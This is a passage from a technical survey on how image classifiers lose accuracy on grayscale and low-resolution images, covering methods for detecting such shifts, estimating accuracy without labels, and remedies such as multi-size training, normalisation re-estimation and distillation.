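On the badly resized images, a formula that uses no information about objects had an AUROC of at least 0.91, higher than several published detectors. On the correctly resized images, it was close to chance. The two methods trained without labels lost 5 to 11 points and the ordinary classifier lost 1 to 3, so the fault inflated some detectors' scores much more than others'. The corrected collections also contain newly sampled images, so the resizing artefacts may not explain the whole difference.

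If only the low-resolution images pass through a particular resizing program or file format, a detector may learn to recognise the effects of that program or format instead of the low resolution. Sending the normal images through the same steps, without reducing their resolution, avoids this.

### Detected changes that do no harm

A significant test result means that two groups of images differ, but the difference may not affect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects seen from one half of a full turn and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their statistical tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly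 further to the right, which does not harm classifiers.

Larger samples make alarms about harmless changes more likely. With 100 images in each group, a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level flags a change only when the gap between the cumulative distributions reaches about 19 percentage points. With 10,000 images in each group, a gap of 2 points is enough. A busy system that tests every day's images would eventually flag a change in season or a new camera setting.

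A test can also make the opposite error and miss a change completely, because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, many different images can produce the same values once they are reduced to a few numbers. If a network confidently labels grey lemons as limes and about as many grey limes as lemons, its softmax outputs for the whole batch may look normal. The direct colour check would detect this change, but it would flag a batch of grey cars just as strongly, even though Alsallakh and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's score for wheeled vehicles fell by only 3 points in grayscale. An alarm is therefore a reason to estimate how much accuracy the classifier has lost, since the alarm itself doesn't measure the loss.

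## Estimating accuracy without labels

An archivist with 5,000 grey scans needs to know how many of a classifier's labels are right, but nobody has labelled the scans by hand. The archivist usually has the classifier and a validation set of ordinary labelled photographs that the classifier was not trained on. Several methods use these to estimate accuracy on a batch of unlabelled images.

### Three estimates from confidence

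The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the n new images:

AC = (1/n) Σ max_i p_i.

This is correct only if the classifier is neither overconfident nor underconfident on the new images. The difference of confidences corrects for the overconfidence measured on the validation set:

DoC = A_val − (AC_val − AC_new),

where A_val is the accuracy on the validation set. It is correct if confidence falls by as many points as accuracy.

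Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC estimates accuracy as the share of new images with confidence above a threshold t, chosen so that the share of validation images with confidence above t equals the validation accuracy.

For example, a classifier might give ten labelled colour photographs and ten unlabelled grey ones these confidences.

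| Photographs | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Colour, right label | 99%, 97%, 95%, 92%, 85%, 80%, 70% |
| Colour, wrong label | 90%, 60%, 45% |
| Grey, unlabelled | 96%, 91%, 88%, 78%, 72%, 66%, 58%, 52%, 47%, 35% |

The classifier got seven of the ten colour photographs right. ATC therefore uses a confidence threshold of 75%, which seven colour photographs exceed. Four of the ten grey photographs exceed it, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 40% on the grey photographs. The mean confidence is 81.3% on the colour photographs and 68.3% on the grey ones. Average confidence therefore gives an estimate of 68%, while the difference of confidences subtracts the 13-point drop in confidence from the 70% colour accuracy to give 57%.

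Some answers above the threshold are wrong, like the photograph at 90%, and some below it are right, like the one at 70%. The method still works as long as these two groups stay equal in size on the new images.

Ten images are too few in practice, because any threshold from 70% to just under 80% would fit the colour photographs equally well. Depending on the threshold chosen, the estimated accuracy on the grey ones would range from 50% to 30%.

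Garg and colleagues tested the three estimates on many shifts. The table shows each estimate's average distance from the true accuracy, in percentage points, for a DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling on normal images.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
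| CIFAR-100, synthetic corruptions | 13.1 | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Man-made objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

Without temperature scaling, average confidence misestimated accuracy by 24.6 points on the ImageNet corruptions, and ATC by only 3.3. ATC probably does better because confidence usually falls less than accuracy, and counting the images above a threshold can magnify a small fall. If one image in a hundred drops from 80% to 70% confidence, the average falls by 0.1 points, but the share of images above the threshold falls by one point if the threshold lies between those two values.

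All three methods did badly on unfamiliar subtypes. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that confidence on such images falls only about a third as much as accuracy.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple two-class problem with one reliable feature and one that only tends to match the correct label. They proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly when the second feature becomes more or less misleading. But ATC can overestimate accuracy when the reliable feature no longer reaches its highest values. Strong blur may resemble this second case because it weakens the evidence in every image.

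### Agreement between networks

When two networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so the rate of disagreement also helps estimate accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, 2021) trained the same network twice on the same photographs with different random seeds. The share of unlabelled test images on which the two runs disagreed was close to the error rate.

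They proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated on the images in question. For example, suppose 70% of runs label a picture "dog" and 30% label it "cat". Two random runs disagree with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 42%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of such pictures show dogs and 30% show cats, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. If the pictures were instead half dogs and half cats, the error rate would be 50%, but the runs would still disagree 42% of the time.

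The disagreement method fails when networks are poorly calibrated, as they often are on altered images. Jiang and colleagues tested it on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With ImageNet-pretrained networks, its estimates were approximately right for most pairs of training and test styles, but not for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. In Garg and colleagues' test on ImageNet corruptions, its estimates were off by 6.3 points, better than the difference of confidences but much worse than ATC.

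Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for two models' agreement to equal their accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four images and two badly calibrated models, each right on two images. They agree on one image that both get right and one that both get wrong, so their agreement and accuracy are both 50%. The two are equal only because the models' errors overlap on exactly one image.

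*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy that does not need calibration. The paper plots the accuracy of many networks on normal images against their accuracy on shifted ones, after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645). For many shifts the points lay on a straight line. When they did, the agreement between pairs of networks, meaning how often both give the same answer, also lay on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a user can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted images from its known accuracy on normal ones.

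For CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on normal images, this line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy on the foggy images. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, gives 87.4%.

Where the pattern held, the average error was at most 2 points. It did not hold for wildlife photographs from camera traps or for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. The agreement points were also scattered for those datasets, so a user can tell from unlabelled images that the estimate is unreliable.

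The method needs predictions from a varied set of networks, which are easy to get for ImageNet but not for a private set of classes. The pattern may also fail to hold on pixelated images, at least for older networks. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, VGG-11 made fewer errors than AlexNet on normal photographs but more on pixelated ones.

### Why no method works for every shift

Each of these estimates depends on an assumption that we cannot confirm from the unlabelled images. Suppose a classifier labels grey photographs of fruit as lemons if they are bright and limes if they are dark. In the validation set, half the pictures show lemons, 90% of the lemons are bright and 70% of the limes are dark, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In a new batch, 78% of the pictures are bright, which has two possible explanations.

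- Lemons have become more common, making up 80% of the batch, but each fruit looks the same as before. Accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.
- Bright pictures have become more common for some other reason, but a bright picture is still a lemon 75% of the time and a dark one a lime 87.5% of the time. Accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 78%.

The images, the classifier's labels and its confidence are the same in both cases, so any method that uses them to estimate accuracy correctly under the first explanation must be wrong under the second. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the new images can be identified only if the known data determine the probability of each label given each new image.

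According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is the second one, covariate shift. Importance weighting relies on it directly, giving more weight to labelled images that resemble the new batch and computing accuracy with those weights. The method needs labelled images that look like the new ones, but a collection of sharp photographs contains almost none that look like enlarged 32-pixel thumbnails. An archive of old photographs is harder still, because both the image quality and the subjects have changed.

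### Estimators that use more of the output

Newer methods try to improve on ATC by using more than the top probability. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, add dispersity, which measures how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. A classifier that labels every noisy picture "bottle" may be very confident, but its predictions have almost no dispersity. The nuclear norm combines both properties. It takes the matrix P of softmax probabilities, with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes, and adds up its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix extends in each independent direction:

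N = ‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) · n).

With two images and two classes, N is 1 if the model confidently gives the images different labels, 0.71 if it confidently gives both the same label, and 0.5 if it gives each label a probability of 50%. Average confidence is 100% in the first two cases.

Deng and colleagues measured how well such scores track a model's true accuracy across altered versions of its test set. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains.

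| Model and test sets | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, corrupted ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, corrupted ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXt, corrupted ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-101, corrupted bird photographs | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

The nuclear norm was much steadier across models. But R² does not give the size of the error, and N is not itself an accuracy. To convert N to an accuracy, a user has to make many altered copies of a labelled set and fit a line through the results. The nuclear norm also became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, as is often the case in real collections, whereas average confidence and the difference of confidences stayed reliable.

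*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the raw class scores instead of the probabilities. It places reference points, called anchors, among the scores of the validation images. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that an image with similar scores is classified correctly, and its effect fades with distance. The method learns the position, strength and reach of each anchor from the validation labels. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances over the new images.

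The table gives the average error in points. Optimal transport, an existing method, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the expected class proportions.

| Test set | Average confidence | ATC | Optimal transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
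| MNIST-M (digits on colour backgrounds) | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office-31 (office objects from three sources) | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA avoided the very large errors of the other methods, but on synthetic corruptions, the group that includes pixelation, ATC was better.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address class imbalance in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. A network trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident on them and underconfident on rare ones, so a single temperature or threshold does not suit either group. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate temperature, correction or threshold for each predicted class and can average several of the resulting estimates.

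Li and colleagues tested it on 197 shifts: 95 corrupted versions each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and seven skin lesion collections from other institutions. The two CIFAR training sets were deliberately uneven. Fitting each class separately reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. The combined version had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. This result may look better than it should because they chose different combinations for different tasks. One class-specific method alone reached 2.9.

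MOVAL was much less accurate when the new batch contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes. Class-specific fitting reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful. Li and colleagues describe MOVAL as an aid to monitoring and recommend checking it against a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

### Does a stable label mean a correct one?

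Another idea is to test whether a label survives small changes to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six altered copies of each image. They rotated it by 2 degrees, raised its brightness by 10%, raised its contrast by 10%, added weak noise, blurred it slightly and compressed it as a JPEG. The consistency score is

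C = ½ S + ½ (1 − D),

where S is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.08 on average, C is 0.88.

The study covered 201 evaluations on everyday objects, scenes and retinal scans. In every family of models, consistency was worse than confidence at finding errors on unaltered images. For convolutional networks with fixed ImageNet weights and a new output layer, the error-detection AUROC was 0.82 for consistency and 0.88 for confidence. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

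Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. A label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where γ is the gap between the two highest class scores and Δ is the change in the scores. If the top scores are 5 and 3, the cheapest way to close the gap of 2 is to lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 1, a change of length √2. Consistency can therefore add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same gap move by different amounts. On unaltered images they hardly did. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

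The proof also provides a guarantee. A user measures how far the scores of unlabelled calibration images move, then certifies new images whose gap is large enough. At a 5% error limit, the rule certified 23% of images. Of these, 98.9% had the right label, compared with 82.6% of the rest. But the rule certified less than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so it would offer little help with a degraded batch.

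Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on the benchmark's 19 official corruptions at five strengths. Adding consistency to confidence helped more on corruptions where the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88). They were most overconfident on the four kinds of noise, by 38 points on average. On noise, adding consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13, probably because a slight blur removes some of the noise and changes predicted labels that the noise had caused.

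The gain depended on the labelled examples used to learn how to combine consistency with confidence.

| Labelled examples | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| All corruptions except noise | 0.002 |

Someone with labelled examples of the same noise could measure accuracy on them. A combination learned from other corruptions lowered the AUROC by 0.046 on blur, the corruption family closest to an enlarged thumbnail. A blurred picture may change so little under these mild operations that the classifier keeps giving it the same wrong label.

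A classifier's wrong predictions can also be stable when the mix of classes differs between training and test data. In one set of retinal scans, 47% of the training images were normal and 8% came from the rarest of the four classes. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, networks were about 57% to 66% accurate but had consistency scores of about 93% to 95%. Correcting for the change in class proportions closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

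Consistency detected adversarial attacks much better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.83 versus 0.37 on weak attacks. Attackers could evade it by also making the wrong label stable, but their attacks then succeeded much less often.

Kalita and Singh tested accuracy estimation on a smaller scale, with six corruptions of their own and four ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. ATC's estimates differed from the true accuracy by 4.9 points on average, while those from average confidence differed by 9.1. Using the consistency score instead of confidence in ATC raised its error to 12.4 points.

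### Choosing a method for a colour or resolution change

ATC has the best evidence for pixelated images. Its error averaged 2 to 5 points on synthetic corruptions in the studies by Garg and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kalita and Singh. These averages mix pixelation with other corruptions, so the error on thumbnails could be larger, particularly at 16 pixels, where Rohlfs found that confidence is a poor indicator of correctness. ConvNeXt's low R² is another reason for caution, and comparing ATC's estimate with the nuclear norm could reveal when ATC fails.

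None of these studies tests grayscale directly, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. In Zhang and colleagues' test on differently stained tissue slides, mean confidence apparently hardly changed when accuracy fell by about 10 points, so the difference of confidences would have missed nearly all of the loss. Baek and colleagues' lines also did not hold on tissue slides from different hospitals. When Deng and colleagues ranked 45 models on such slides, ATC's ranking had a correlation of 0.11 with the true one, compared with 0.77 for the nuclear norm. All of this evidence comes from a two-class medical task, but it suggests that confidence-based estimates can miss almost all of the accuracy lost to a colour change.

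A user can simulate grayscale conversion exactly, so running the classifier on converted copies of the labelled colour photographs measures the loss of accuracy directly, without any assumption about confidence. The same works for thumbnails, smaller input sizes and padded canvases if the user knows how the new images were prepared. The measured loss applies to the new images only if they show similar subjects in similar proportions and have no other faults, which would not be true of most archives. Fitting the ATC threshold on the converted photographs instead of the colour ones could correct for some of the remaining difference, but none of these studies tested this.

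Labelling a few of the new images avoids most of these problems. If the true accuracy is 70%, a random sample of 100 images gives an estimate that is off by about 3.7 points on average. By the same calculation, about 55 labelled images match ATC's error of 4.9 points in Kalita and Singh's test, and about 215 match its 2.5 points on ImageNet corruptions. The sample's error does not depend on the kind of shift, so for a single batch of grey scans, an hour or two of labelling is probably better than using any of the estimators. The estimators are more useful when a system receives new batches every day, or when only an expert can label the images.

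## Remedies and what they reveal about the causes

A remedy can show why a network failed as well as how to fix it. Any accuracy that a remedy restores had been lost because the test images differed from the training images, not because they lacked information. A failed remedy is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better one might still succeed.

### Refitting the last layers

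Touvron and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained at 224 pixels and trained it for 60 more passes through the training photographs, at a new input size and with the images prepared as in testing. They updated only the final layer and the last batch normalisation, leaving every convolutional filter unchanged. The table compares the resulting model with the same architecture trained from scratch at the new size.

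| Input size | Unchanged network | New final layer | New final layer and last normalisation | Trained from scratch at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 63.2% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 78.2% |

At 64 pixels the repair gained 12.3 points and full retraining gained 33.8, so only about a third of the mismatch can be fixed at the output. The rest probably lies in the earlier filters, which learned from objects about four times as large. At 384 pixels, however, the repaired network beat the retrained one, and its training took 151 hours of computation instead of 349.

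Networks also adapt more easily to larger images than to smaller ones. A ResNet-50 trained at 128 pixels scored 75.7% at 224 without repair and 77.1% with it, slightly above the 77.0% of a network trained at 224. A network trained at 224 and tested at 128 was still 5.6 points less accurate after repair than one trained at 128. Apparent object size, which the training crops inflate, explains much of this asymmetry. By the earlier formula, objects appear about 1.4 times as large as in training in the first case and less than half as large in the second.

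The repair needs labelled photographs, and the refitted layers suit only one input size, so a system that receives several sizes would need a separate copy of these layers for each.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

A cheaper repair needs no labels. Batch normalisation converts each output y of a channel into

y′ = γ (y − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the channel's average and variance over the training images, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Re-estimation replaces μ and σ² with values measured on the new images and leaves everything else alone.

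Suppose a texture filter's outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on sharp photographs, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on blurred ones. An output of 1.5 is then strong for a blurred photograph. If batch normalization uses the stored mean and standard deviation from sharp photographs, with γ = 1 and β = 0, it turns this output into −0.5, which the following ReLU sets to zero. If it uses the values measured on blurred photographs, it turns the output into +1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

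The evidence on remedies for resized images is thin and not very encouraging. Touvron and colleagues shifted each channel's distribution before the last ReLU to match the one in training. Accuracy rose only from 29.4% to 29.8% at 64 pixels, and fell from 77.7% to 76.8% at 384. That layer's statistics alone are therefore a small part of the problem. Re-estimating the statistics in every layer could recover more accuracy, because errors may build up across layers.

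Wang and colleagues provide indirect support for adjusting every layer. Their resolution-switchable networks share all filters between input sizes but keep separate normalisation constants for each size, and they report that the separate constants were necessary. Because the filters were trained at every size, this result does not show how new constants would affect an ordinary pretrained network.

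Re-estimation also needs a batch of images that share the same alteration, because averages taken over a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs suit neither. The batch needs varied subjects too, since photographs of nothing but strawberries would shift the statistics whatever their quality. Re-estimation doesn't apply to most vision transformers, because they use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for each image and has no stored values to update.

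### Training at several sizes

Refitting the output leaves most of the mismatch on small images, so the obvious next step is to train the whole network on several sizes. Wang and colleagues fed each training photograph to one network at 224, 192, 160, 128 and 96 pixels and added up the losses. The shared network did better than a separate ResNet-18 for each size, except at 96 pixels.

They then used the five sizes to teach one another. A weighted average of the network's raw scores at all five sizes,

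z₀ = Σ_s α_s z_s,

serves as a teacher, and the loss pushes the prediction at each size towards it. The method learns the weights α_s during training. This helps because a larger image is not always easier to classify. Among the separately trained networks, the 96-pixel one correctly labelled 5.2% of validation photographs that the 192-pixel one got wrong. Some of that overlap is just the difference between two training runs, but within the single shared network the figure was still 3.8%. These photographs probably suffer from a framing or size mismatch at 192 pixels, since the larger version contains all the detail of the smaller one.

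The share of photographs labelled correctly at 224 pixels but not at 96 rose from 13.2% with separate networks to 15.2% with plain shared training, then fell to 12.2% once the averaged teacher was added. Sharing filters alone favoured the large images, and adding the teacher more than reversed this effect.

ResFormer, a transformer that Tian and colleagues designed with position codes for changing grids, gains even more from this kind of training. Each training step uses copies of every photograph at 128, 160 and 224 pixels. An extra loss term pulls the classification token of each smaller copy towards that of the next larger one. The table shows the small model's accuracy, including at sizes that no version trained on.

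| Test size | Trained at 224 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 128, 160 and 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 57.8% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 75.5% | 78.2% |
| 224 | 80.8% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| 384 | 80.7% | 69.6% | 82.7% |
| 640 | 73.3% | 45.3% | 80.7% |

The version trained at three sizes lost 8.6 points between 224 and 96 pixels, while DeiT-S lost 62. Missing detail probably accounts for only part of the 8.6-point loss, since this version had never trained at 96 pixels.

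Part of the improvement may come from extra training rather than the variety of sizes. The three copies together have 1.8 times as many pixels as one 224-pixel image, and each training step processes three times as many images. Tian and colleagues also tried using one size per batch and changing the size between batches. This version scored 75.7% at 128 pixels and 80.3% at 224. They consider this a poor result because it barely matches separate models trained for each size. It is still a good choice for someone who needs one model, because it scores 4.3 points higher at 128 pixels than the model trained only at 224 and half a point lower at 224.

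In the same experiment, Tian and colleagues gave the model an ordinary learned table of position codes, interpolated to each grid, and trained it at all three sizes. It scored 77.4% at 128 pixels and 81.3% at 224, both within a point of its scores with the special codes. Accuracy dropped clearly only on images much larger than any in training. A transformer can therefore learn to handle a stretched table if training includes similar stretching.

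### Adding trained tokens for thumbnails

Thumbnails enlarged to the usual input size have a normal grid and normal object sizes, so the repairs above have little to correct. The remaining problems are missing detail and the network's unfamiliarity with heavy blur. Pathak and colleagues, who built the LR0.FM benchmark, tried to reduce the second with a method called LR-TK0, which freezes all of a vision-language model's weights.

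LR-TK0 adds a trained vector to each patch's vector, once after the image is cut into patches and again before every transformer block. A base-sized model with 196 patches and 12 blocks needs 196 × 13 = 2,548 of these added vectors, which are trained in four steps.

1. An image generator produces sharp training pictures from 7,000 captions, with 30 pictures per caption. The pictures have no labels and do not come from any of the benchmark's datasets.
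2. The original model, without the added vectors, turns each sharp picture into an embedding. This frozen copy is the teacher.
3. The same model with the added vectors, called the student, embeds the sharp picture and shrunken copies of it, at sizes drawn from 16 to 128 pixels.
4. A contrastive loss rewards the student when its embedding of a picture is closer to the teacher's embedding of that picture than to those of other pictures.

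The student also has to match the teacher on sharp images, so the added vectors cannot raise accuracy on thumbnails by lowering it on sharp images. The table shows average accuracy over the benchmark's 15 datasets.

| Image shrunk to | EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 | With LR-TK0 | MetaCLIP-B/16 | With LR-TK0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.1% | 31.3% | 23.4% | 30.2% |
| 32 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 51.0% |
| 64 | 65.2% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
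| 224 (original) | 69.6% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The added vectors are the same for every picture, so they cannot supply detail about a particular one. They only change how the frozen layers process what the thumbnail still contains. The gain at 16 pixels must therefore come from information that the model was already receiving but not using. However, LR-TK0 recovered only 3.2 of the 41.5 points that EVA-02-CLIP lost at 16 pixels, and 6.8 of the 46.0 that MetaCLIP lost.

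Missing detail may not explain all the rest. Adding fixed vectors changes the model only slightly, and a model trained from the start on millions of thumbnails might do much better. However, when Pathak and colleagues fine-tuned the last four blocks of EVA-02-CLIP, its average relative accuracy at 16 pixels fell from 38.0% to 31.1%, whereas adding vectors to the frozen model raised it to 42.3%. The generated pictures were probably too few and too limited in variety to retrain the model without damaging its general knowledge.

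A simpler version places 50 trained vectors beside the patches before the first block, instead of adding vectors throughout. Its weighted robustness was about the same at 16 pixels (35.5 against 35.4), but at 32 pixels it scored 64.1, below the more complex version's 66.4 and slightly below the unmodified model's 64.8.

### Sharpening the image first

Super-resolution software enlarges a small picture by adding plausible fine detail. It could be used before classification without changing the classifier. Pathak and colleagues tested five such programs with EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, and all five lowered its accuracy. The baseline here differs from the one in the previous table because they cropped the images earlier.

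| Treatment of the thumbnail | 16 pixels | 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enlargement | 25.0% | 51.2% |
| BSRGAN | 8.8% | 26.9% |
| ESRGAN | 10.0% | 28.9% |
| SwinIR | 12.7% | 34.3% |
| AddSR | 15.0% | 35.2% |
| Inf-DiT | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary enlargement, with LR-TK0 | 28.4% | 52.0% |

Sharpening cannot add information about the label. It could have put the thumbnail into a form that the classifier handles better, but these programs apparently made it harder to classify. A sharpener that turns a brown smudge into convincing bark gives the classifier false evidence about an image that was only ambiguous before. Pathak and colleagues found that the programs failed to reconstruct 16-pixel pictures from outside their training domain.

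The result may not hold for milder blur. Many of these programs work best on inputs of at least 64 pixels, where EVA-02-CLIP loses only about 4 points with ordinary enlargement, so they could do little to improve results there either.

### Teaching a network to manage without colour

The remedies for missing colour address what the network learned to rely on. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a teacher network trained without colour, a ResNet-34 trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so its output is mostly edges. The teacher labelled 48.4% of such recordings correctly.

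The student was another ResNet-34, trained on the ordinary colour photographs with the loss

L = (1 − α) · CE + α T² · KL.

CE is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's for the same photograph, with both networks' scores first divided by a temperature T. With α = 0.2 and T = 3, the label term has a weight of 0.8 and the teacher term a weight of 0.2 × 3² = 1.8.

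Kihara and colleagues compared this student with others of the same architecture that had different teachers, or none.

| Training of the ResNet-34 | Colour | Grayscale | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 62.5% | 85% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 64.6% | 93% |
| Grayscale teacher | 74.6% | 69.5% | 93% |
| Colour teacher | 74.7% | 63.0% | 84% |
| Teacher trained on edge maps | 71.2% | 65.1% | 91% |
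| Adversarial training, no teacher | 66.0% | 49.5% | 75% |

The event-camera teacher reduced the accuracy loss in grayscale from 11.5 points to 5.1, but much of that reduction came from lower accuracy in colour. Its student is the better choice only if more than about two thirds of the images are grey. A student with a grayscale teacher had the same relative accuracy and was about 5 points better on both kinds of image. A plain colour teacher made almost no difference in grayscale, so having a teacher does not by itself explain the benefit.

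The grayscale control also gives an estimate of how much accuracy is lost because colour itself is missing. It scored 7.1 points more on grey photographs than the ordinary network, so at least 60% of the original loss came from a mismatch that training could correct. For ResNet-34 on these 1,000 classes, missing colour accounts for at most the other 4.4 points. Kihara and colleagues describe the distillation images for this control as grayscale, so the student probably trained on grey photographs as well as learning from a grey teacher. If so, adding grey copies to the training data might give much of the same improvement. The estimate holds whether or not the student trained on grey photographs.

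Adversarial training, in which a network learns from photographs altered to fool it, made the problem worse. Kihara and colleagues suggest that it discourages the use of fine texture, which leaves the network more dependent on colour. Consistent with this, the adversarially trained network was 11.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one on pictures with rotated hues. A preference for shape does not guarantee tolerance of missing colour either. A network trained on both ordinary photographs and ones repainted in artistic styles relied more on shape than the ordinary network, but both scored 62.5% in grayscale.

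Each student was trained with only one random seed, so differences of a point or less in the table may be due to chance. The event-camera teacher's student kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network on mildly pixelated images but less on heavily pixelated ones, probably because strong pixelation breaks up the edges the student had learned to use.

### Gains that do not carry over

A remedy for one alteration often does nothing for another. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They then tested it on photographs with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look similar to people, but the network did no better than chance.

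Training with noise did little for grayscale accuracy either. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 trained with Gaussian noise scored 63.3%, less than a point above the ordinary network. Training at several sizes generalised much better, since ResFormer improved at 96 and 640 pixels without being trained at those sizes. One likely reason is that input sizes, unlike kinds of noise, lie on a single scale, so training at 128 and 224 pixels already covers most of what changes at 96.

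Training can also remove an ability that the network needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A coloured spotlight made such policies fail. To protect them, the researchers randomly changed the hue (by up to 180 degrees in either direction), saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images.

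On one set of simulated tasks, the policy with the defence succeeded 89.8% of the time in colour and 90.5% in grayscale, while the policy without it fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. But few of the simulated tasks required the policy to tell apart objects of the same shape by colour. When a real robot arm had to pick a red or a blue ball as instructed, the policy succeeded in 78.8% of trials without the defence and 48.8% with it. In 37 of the 41 failures with the defence, the policy picked the ball of the wrong colour.

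The experimenters froze the policy's vision encoder, so colour information probably still reached the trained layers, which had learned to ignore it. This supports the earlier caution about linear probes.

Keeping the hue fixed and varying everything else raised this policy's success rate on the two balls to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The saturation changes still made about one in forty training images nearly grey, so occasional grey images did not stop the policy from using colour. The random hues were the harmful part, because they made a ball's colour useless for telling which ball the instruction meant.

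A second policy, π0.5, benefited much less. It succeeded in 47.5% of trials without protection, 40.0% with random hues and 51.3% with hue fixed. With 80 trials per condition, these differences are within the margin of error. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its original training had already left it poor at distinguishing colours.

Classifiers face the same trade-off in a milder form. Singh and colleagues changed image colours during training, which improved their bird classifier on grayscale images but made it worse on colour images. That training would look like a clear success on a grayscale test alone, so the test should be paired with a colour test on classes that differ mainly in colour.
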